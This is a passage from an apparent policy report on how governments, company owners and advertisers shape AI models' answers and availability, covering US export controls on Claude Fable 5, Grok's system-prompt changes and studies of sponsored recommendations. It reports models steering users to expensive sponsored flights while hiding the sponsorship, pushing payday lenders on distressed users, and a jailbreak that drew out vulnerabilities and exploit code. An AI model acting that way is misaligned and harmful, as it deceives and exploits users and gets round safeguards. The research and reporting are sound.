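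Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Safety could be the real reason, since a model that finds weaknesses in software is dangerous until somebody repairs them. But a senior official also told Politico that the rule applied "because they're American companies". That reason would apply equally to a harmless model, and it puts American systems ahead of British ones that may have the same weaknesses. Still, a rule for every model has some logic, because nobody knows how dangerous a new model is until someone has tested it.

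The administration soon changed its mind. On October 11, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Telegraph report that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Two days later, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as an open question because the framework had not been published.

The order of testing matters even if both governments eventually test every model. If the British institute gets a model only after its release, any fault that only the institute would have found reaches users before the institute can find it.

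### Who directs the testers

CAISI's position became less secure during 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change of approach. Transformer reports that the department removed the details of the agreements from its website that same month without explanation.

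In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) based this on a story in The Information, in which a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

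On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to answer informally to one of its offices. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. The centre had no permanent leader, and its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result. A White House that must decide quickly about a dangerous model also has good reason to want the testers nearby.

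The arrangement still makes influence harder to rule out. Cairncross helped stop the public reports, his office asked for American tests before British ones, and he now helps direct the testers. A director with a fixed term and a duty to publish could resist pressure more easily than staff with no permanent leader. Informal reporting also tends to leave fewer records, and an investigator would need those records to tell a change in the tests from a change in the models.

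### Comparison with China's official tests

In China, under the standard described earlier, a political test helps decide whether a service may launch to the public. The selection effect there is at least partly intended, because the test counts some politically approved answers and refusals as successes.

A pass mark selects less strongly than a contest for the best score. Suppose that half of all candidates pass and that the correlation between score and slant is 0.5, as in the earlier example. Those that pass score an average of 0.80 standard deviations above the mean for all candidates, and their expected slant is 0.40 standard deviations above the mean. The effect is larger if the pass mark is stricter, or if the test rewards slant more directly and so has a higher correlation. China's limit on wrongful refusals works in the other direction, since a developer can't pass by having the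 model refuse everything.

CAISI's political scores, by contrast, do not decide whether an American company may release a model. The closest American equivalent is the government's right to test for bias in the models it buys. A company whose model fails risks losing government business but can still sell to the public. American developers therefore have much less reason to train their models to agree with the government.

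China is more open about its criteria, however. Anyone can read the pass marks in its standard and work out what developers are aiming for, while the American benchmark is classified and the framework around it is unpublished. But Chinese developers prepare their own test questions, so they have some room to choose easy ones.

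## Decisions about who may use a model

An access policy can change what people get from AI without changing any model. A company or government can decide who may use a model based on nationality, location or who owns the user's employer. It can also limit a model to approved partners, give different groups different versions, or delay a release. People denied a model under such a policy can usually still use an older or weaker one.

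Differences in which model a company offers in each country can mislead anyone who looks for slant. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot the same question from two countries and gets a vaguer answer in the second. The company may have trained the model to avoid the subject, or it may offer a weaker model there. The researcher can't tell which without knowing what version answered.

A decision about access can also change the answers that every user gets, for example if a government lets a company release a model only with tighter filters. The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came close to this.

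### Companies' own rules

Companies also exclude users when no government has ordered them to. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving firms under Chinese ownership, including those that operate outside China. This rule limits who can be a customer and does not change what Claude tells anyone else.

Some of Fable 5's filters depend on the request rather than the customer. When it launched the model on June 9, 2026, Anthropic said it had previously found large-scale attempts to distil Claude and train competing models "in authoritarian countries". Fable 5 therefore passes requests that look like distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that also takes over requests about hacking and biology. Anthropic said it did this because copied abilities could spread without safeguards. The filter also protects the company from competitors and can affect users in any country if their requests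 resemble distillation.

Another filter covered help with training advanced language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 at first gave users who asked for this help worse answers without telling them. After complaints, Anthropic began openly sending these requests to Opus 4.8 instead. From outside, a silent downgrade looks like a lack of ability, so telling users about the switch makes the restriction much easier to detect.

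OpenAI has set similar limits. In September it announced that only trusted testers would initially get access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department intervened three days after Fable 5 became public. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

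Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports the government's account from an unnamed official. The official said the administration was alarmed by another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos, tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The official referred to Mythos, but the Amazon report was about Fable 5. This matters because Anthropic had deliberately lifted the hacking safeguards on Mythos 5 for its partners, which left much less to bypass.

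The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, even those inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was the first known use of US export controls on a specific advanced AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

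The department didn't publish its legal reasoning, but Lawfare describes the likely basis. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the rule fits this case. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives only its outputs, but Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls bureau, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

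Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that night. Even a nationality check at login would have missed some people. As Greenberg Traurig points out, many companies build models into internal tools that send requests automatically, so a foreign employee of an American customer could use Fable 5 without logging in to it. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

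### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic disputed the danger the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling every model with such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

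By June 30 Anthropic had tried the tasks in the Amazon report on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. If the results are accurate, the reported example gave attackers almost nothing new. But they don't rule out that a similar technique could unlock abilities that only Fable 5 had. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of attack, although Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

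The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says the company failed to take Amazon's warning seriously. Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding.

### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. This version, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, to a list of users the government had approved. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes officials' concern that some of Anthropic's earlier partners were too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company.

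Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and computing power for official testing and research. None of these published commitments concerns what Claude says about politics or the United States.

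In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "ensure alignment across the US Government". In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Bove took this to mean alignment with American interests, but Lutnick may only have meant that the agencies agreed with one another.

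### The new filter

Anthropic changed the safeguards before Fable 5 returned. It worked closely with the government to train a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

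A restriction on access therefore ended with a change in the answers people get. In July, someone who asked Fable 5 about a routine bug was more likely to get a reply from Opus 4.8 than someone who asked the same thing on June 10. Nothing suggests that the weights changed. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, in Tom's Hardware, explains that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities and that the filter only intercepts the request.

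An example with invented numbers shows why few users might notice. Suppose Fable 5 fixes 90% of bugs, Opus 4.8 fixes 70%, and the filter randomly diverts a share f of harmless debugging requests to Opus 4.8. The overall success rate is 0.9(1 − f) + 0.7f. If f doubles from 5% to 10%, the overall rate falls only from 89% to 88%, although the success rate on diverted requests is 20 percentage points lower. A researcher would detect the change much faster by counting the notices about Opus 4.8 than by scoring the answers.

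It is less clear how much of the change the government caused. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns, but the published conditions do not mention this filter. Anthropic updates its filters regularly and would probably have blocked the technique eventually. However, it considered the jailbreak minor and had promised at launch to work on reducing false alarms. The order probably made Anthropic act sooner and may have made the filter stricter than it would otherwise have been.

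### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, at first only to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the offices asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The request was informal, unlike the order to Anthropic.

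OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26 and confirmed that it had done so at the government's request. It said it had told the government which partners were taking part, which doesn't necessarily mean that officials chose or approved them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes a blog post in which the company opposed making such a process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and people who defend computer systems.

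The public got GPT-5.6 on July 9. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had given permission and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to Executive Order 14409, which rules out compulsory licensing of new models. But OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the order that took Fable 5 offline, so it had reason to think that refusing would be risky. However, Axios' source said that the company had already been working with officials on the release before the Fable 5 order.

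The table shows who could use the three models on the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Selected partners | Not released |
| June 13 | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations | A small group of partners |
| July 1 | The public, with the new filter | Approved US organisations | A small group of partners |
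| July 9 | The public, with the new filter | Selected organisations | The public |

### Approved partners and the threat of export controls

In July the government reportedly took more control over who gets the most capable models. Until then Anthropic had chosen the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report in which two unnamed people said the government would now have to approve both partner lists. One of them said Gold Eagle, a new White House programme for sharing information about software vulnerabilities, would decide which companies could use new models. A White House official again replied that participation was voluntary and that the government does not approve releases.

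In October Emil Michael, a senior official, openly defended using export controls against companies that don't cooperate. He had negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic and was by then also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes his remarks as a vow. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that interviewers had asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and that Michael said they were. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department as another option.

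Michael also claimed that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. This fits the June account of a failed request followed by a letter, but Michael is the only source for the exact timing. The Commerce Department issues export controls, not the Pentagon, but Michael handles the task force's relations with AI companies, so those companies have good reason to take the remark seriously. A company might delay a model or tighten a filter because of such a threat, leaving no order for an investigator to find.

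### The cryptography findings

Encryption protects online banking and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. On December 3, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates closely with it, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

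*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Google had also, to a lesser extent, told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA on December 8 disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, so the evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources.

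The companies' account is narrower. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer standards, which should also withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

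By itself, this restriction on knowledge need not affect any public model. But the companies also said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help anyone develop new attacks. Claude or ChatGPT may therefore decline questions from cryptographers that it used to answer. The companies did not say whether the government had asked for these safeguards.

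VandeHei also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The story doesn't name any of the rejected models, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the White House's statements that companies need no permission. If it is true, part of the government's influence is over models that the public never sees, and tests of public models cannot measure that part.

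### Security and competition

The security case for restricting access starts with the companies' descriptions of their models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A short delay in wider access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same help. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

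David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known objection. After the request to OpenAI, he recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by supporting innovation, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril". In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks then added that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules".

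Much of this disagreement depends on how far ahead the American models are. If Chinese models are just as good at hacking, restricting American ones does little to stop attackers and leaves defenders worse off. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* mentions two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, by contrast, put that model's overall capabilities about six months behind. If the lead is that long, the 18 days without Fable 5 and the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 used up little of it, but a slow approval process for every new model could use up much more.

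A rule based on nationality also restricts allies. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would bar Britain from the best American models. The argument for such a rule is that foreign governments or companies may protect a model less well than American ones would, as officials feared with the South Korean partner. That is a reason to check particular users, but it doesn't obviously justify excluding every foreigner.

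Many critics objected less to government involvement than to the lack of fixed rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". But published benchmarks would bring back the problem of companies training models specifically to pass them.

Others doubt that export controls can work on software at all. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the controls need physical chokepoints, such as goods with serial numbers that inspectors can track. The June order suggests that controls can work on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because Anthropic cut off every customer within hours. But it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. R Street's argument is much stronger for published weights, which people can copy and run without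 the developer's help.

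## Company owners, advertisers and access to markets

Company owners and advertisers can shape a model's answers by the same technical means as governments. An owner doesn't need a law or a contract to do this, because the company's employees write the system prompt.

The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (called SpaceXAI by October 2026). Grok replies to users in public on X, Musk's social network, so outsiders often notice when its behaviour changes.

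### Changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found that it had been told to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction protected both xAI's owner and the sitting president, though nothing suggests that the government asked for it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, and The Decoder (2025) notes that the company gave the same explanation for a second incident in May.

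On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites its reply to a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics. According to xAI, someone had altered the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give "a specific response on a political topic". The company reversed the change. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), it said the change had bypassed its normal review and promised new checks. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*.

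xAI did not name the employee. Musk had often raised the same subject himself, so the change suited the owner's known views, but that doesn't show that he ordered it. An employee acting alone and an employee following a private order would have produced the same replies. Only the company's records could tell them apart.

The next change was probably a deliberate company decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that in early July Grok was given new instructions to assume that some information from the media is biased. Musk had earlier criticised the chatbot for "parroting" established media. Around the same time, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

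That same week Grok also posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". It is hard to believe that anyone at xAI wanted this.

### When a model looks up its owner's opinion

Days later the programmer Simon Willison found that Grok was checking Musk's posts before it answered controversial questions, as Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes. Grok displayed these searches, but Willison found no instruction to make them. He guessed that the model could identify xAI's owner and used his opinions to guide its answers. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the system prompt to stop this behavior.

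If that is right, the searches were a side effect of training that nobody had to order. Musk's views still shaped the answers under the counterfactual definition, because different posts could have led to different answers. An investigator who looked only for an order would have missed this influence.

In November 2025 Grok produced answers that rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Musk blamed users for manipulating the chatbot with their prompts. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) treated the praise as a sign that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. Both explanations could be true. The praise was too absurd to have helped Musk much.

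### How far Grok follows Musk

Musk has said which way he wants Grok to lean. When xAI released a test version of Grok 4.20, he and X promoted it as the least "politically correct" chatbot, according to Fox News. But measurements of Grok's politics don't always match that aim. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study in which Americans judged the bias of models released by late summer 2025 and rated Grok the most left-wing. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* compared Grok 4 with three other leading models and found it the harshest on Musk's own companies. In a later *Washington Post* test, every chatbot leaned left, including Grok (Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*).

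A study from October 2026 suggests the opposite. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% (IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026)). According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok still chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

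The 92% is weak evidence of Musk's influence by itself, because GPT was even more one-sided and has no owner with a similar public campaign. Search results may explain part of the figure. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39% of Grok's answers, and posts on X appeared in 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. The researchers also noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, which could have come from xAI and would be worth investigating. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and so doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

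Grok also still produces criticism of Musk. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it criticised him for friendly exchanges with a Nazi on X. An owner can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but what the model learned in training can counteract the new text.

### Do models favour their own makers?

Models can also favour the company that built them without being instructed to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models. In the basic test, a model received the names of two chatbots and a list of good and bad words, and had to put one of the names next to each word. When tested through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of the pairings, where 50%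 would be neutral. Other experiments found similar preferences for the models' companies and chief executives, and in judgments of job candidates and AI technologies.

The preference disappeared when the researchers accessed GPT-4o through the developer API (51% to 53%). That version apparently had no information about which model it was. Adding one line to the system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT restored the preference, to between 91% and 94%. When the line instead identified it as Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o favoured the GPT name in less than 1% of pairings.

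The preference therefore depends on the name in the system prompt, whoever made the model. OpenAI and Google probably did not create it deliberately, since a company trying to promote itself would not want the effect to switch so easily to a rival. But the companies can still benefit, because their own products usually tell the model its real name.

Word association is also very different from advice about what to buy. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested newer models by having each one read a social media post and estimate the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. The researchers varied which AI company the post tagged, and collected 21,000 responses per model. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower for Google.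 Newer models may therefore have only a small bias about their own makers, at least on this question, and it doesn't always favour the maker.

### Sponsorship instructions

An advertiser's interest can enter a model's answers through one sentence in the system prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this on 23 models acting as a flight-booking site's assistant. The prompt suggested that the model favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission. The user asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a sponsored ticket and a similar one at little more than half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline can't explain the results.

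Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored ticket more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Telling the model to consider only the customer's interest lowered the rate in many cases, but often raised it for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, sometimes to over 90%.

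In another experiment, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline. When the models brought up the sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and hid the price 21% of the time. They never gave false facts about either flight, so checking their answers for errors would not reveal the influence.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, these rates fell to 1.0% and zero. A comparison helps less when every sponsor is harmful. When told to promote payday lenders, which offer small, very expensive loans, both OpenAI models did so in all 200 conversations with users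 in financial trouble, and the open-weight models did so in 96%. These figures come from a keyword search that also counts warnings against a lender, though a manual check suggested that this inflated them by less than 2%.

Such measurements are easy to get wrong. Maier and colleagues first got an incorrect sponsored rate of 4.7% because the model judging the answers ran out of space before giving its judgment.

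Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence in nearly the same way as this report defines national influence. For a product x, a user with preferences u and a context c, the effect of an intervention π, such as a sponsorship instruction, is:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The effect of an intervention is the probability that the model recommends the product with the intervention, minus the probability without it. For example, if a model recommends the expensive flight 83% of the time with the instruction and 5% of the time without it (the 5% is an invented figure), the effect is 78 percentage points. The company can measure both probabilities, but outsiders usually can't, because they don't control the system prompt.

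A drop in answer quality won't necessarily reveal an advertisement either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructions to include advertisements lowered models' scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

### What companies promise about advertisements

In the experiments, the sponsor appeared in the answer itself, but most companies say they keep advertisements separate from answers. The table summarises the official positions that Qiu and Mei collected in May 2026.

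| Product | Advertising or shopping feature | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers for some users of the free and cheapest plans | Labelled, separate, no influence on answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, chosen using the whole conversation | A short text explains the link to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries within the overview | Google's existing ad auctions choose the ads |
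| Meta AI | Shopping help; chats may personalise ads on Meta's other services | No disclosure of paid placement in chats |
| Perplexity | Product listings and direct purchases | Advertisers can't pay to appear in related products |
| Claude | None | No ads, no advertiser influence, no unrequested product placement |

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and announced expansions to eight more countries by May. According to *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of OpenAI's announcement, the company matches ads to the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads, and shows none near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. This exclusion makes it harder for a government to buy space beside a question about its own conduct, although a ministry of tourism could presumably still advertise beside a question about holidays.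 Chief executive Sam Altman promised that OpenAI "will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you" (The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*).

By October 2026 a language model was also interpreting users' intentions and running the auctions for ChatGPT's ads, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). This doesn't break the promise, as long as the system that picks the ad doesn't affect the one that writes the answer.

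A little outside evidence suggests that the separation holds. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reports that 88% of advertisers did not appear among the sources of the answer beside their ad. If paying for an ad also bought a mention, that share should be much lower. But KampaignLab is a marketing site. A proper test would compare answers to the same questions with and without the ad. Even that test would miss a gradual effect, in which a company that depends on advertising trains its model to describe shopping in general more favorably.

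### Changing a model to enter a market

A national interest can also shape a model through a company's commercial interests. A government sets a condition for a contract, a licence or entry to its market, and the company meets it to make money. Everyone at the company may truthfully say that the reason was commercial. By the counterfactual definition, the national interest still shaped the model, because a government with different interests would have set a different condition.

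The ChatGPT planned for the UAE is the clearest example of adapting a model. Ordinary users are an obvious market for its local dialect, but demand for a pro-monarchy line would come mainly from the monarchy. The reporting on the project described plans and hopes, and doesn't show how the finished version responds. The nearest measured case is the Emirati university's model based on Qwen2.5, which was less likely to criticise the UAE in Arabic than in English. A local institution built that model, so it is only indirect evidence of what a foreign company would accept.

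A company can instead use a local partner's model. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple had chosen his company's AI for iPhones in China. This could change what Apple's customers read even if Apple wrote no political instructions. Liu and colleagues found a large gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. Their finding isn't a measurement of the AI on iPhones, but it suggests how much can depend on the choice of partner.

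### When ordinary business becomes concealed influence

Companies reply that this is ordinary business. Newspapers carry advertisements, shops promote their own brands, and exporters follow local law. They add that a company that refused to adapt would impose its home country's habits on everyone else. This reply is strong when the person who asks for the change also reads the answers, as with a student who wants the local curriculum. It is much weaker when somebody else asks for it, because the airline, the monarchy and the owner of X all want something from users, who can't bargain with them.

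Influence is concealed when a company changes the substance of an answer to benefit someone other than the user, and the user has no reasonable way to know. An undisclosed commission behind a flight recommendation meets this test, even if every fact in the answer is true. The February instruction to Grok also met it until users found the instruction. A labelled ad below an answer doesn't meet it, and neither does a change of dialect. Leaving out a fact because local law requires it is influence even if users are told, but a notice like the one OpenAI has promised would keep it from being concealed.

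Grok's politics are harder to judge. Musk advertises their general direction, so people who choose Grok for that reason get what they asked for. But they wouldn't expect it to look up Musk's opinion before answering a question about a war. Those searches may have been unintended, and the company couldn't disclose them before noticing them. If it noticed them and said nothing, it would be concealing them.

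## Testing a model's answers from outside

Outsiders can rarely see a company's training data, system prompts or correspondence with officials, but anyone can ask its model questions. The answers can show that the model treats two countries, languages or groups of users differently, though they seldom show why. A good test therefore rules out as many ordinary explanations as possible before anyone counts a difference as slant.

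### Changing one thing at a time

The basic tool is the paired prompt. A tester might ask a model for a leaflet criticising the government of Chile, then for the same leaflet about the government of Thailand. If the model refuses the second request more often, the task and the rest of the wording can't be the reason, because they are the same. A tester can vary features other than the country in the same way, but changing one often changes something else too.

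| What the tester changes | What a gap may reveal | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Country named | Milder or harsher treatment of one government | Real danger to users; how much the model knows about the country |
| Language of the prompt | Slant in the text written in one language | Poor translation; weaker ability in that language |
| Country where the developer is based | Effects of that country's laws or data | Size, age and customers of the models |
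| User's location | Local filters or access policies | A weaker model on offer there |
| Version date | The effect of an update | Everything else in the same update |

Everything outside the chosen row should stay fixed, including the system prompt and the model's settings. Each request should also start a new conversation, because a model that has just criticised one leader may adjust its answer about the next to match. Asking a Chinese model in Chinese and an American model in English would change both the model and the language, so any difference in the answers could come from either.

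### Comparing two gaps

A gap in one model still has innocent explanations. A protest leaflet may simply be more dangerous in Thailand than in Chile, and a cautious model might take that into account. A second model helps to separate this danger from anything peculiar to the first. If R is the refusal rate, the calculation is:

D = (R for A, sensitive − R for A, plain) − (R for B, sensitive − R for B, plain)

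Statisticians call D a difference-in-differences. In Liu and colleagues' paired prompts, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy was 62.1 percentage points for the Chinese models and 22.9 for the American ones, so D is 39.2 points.

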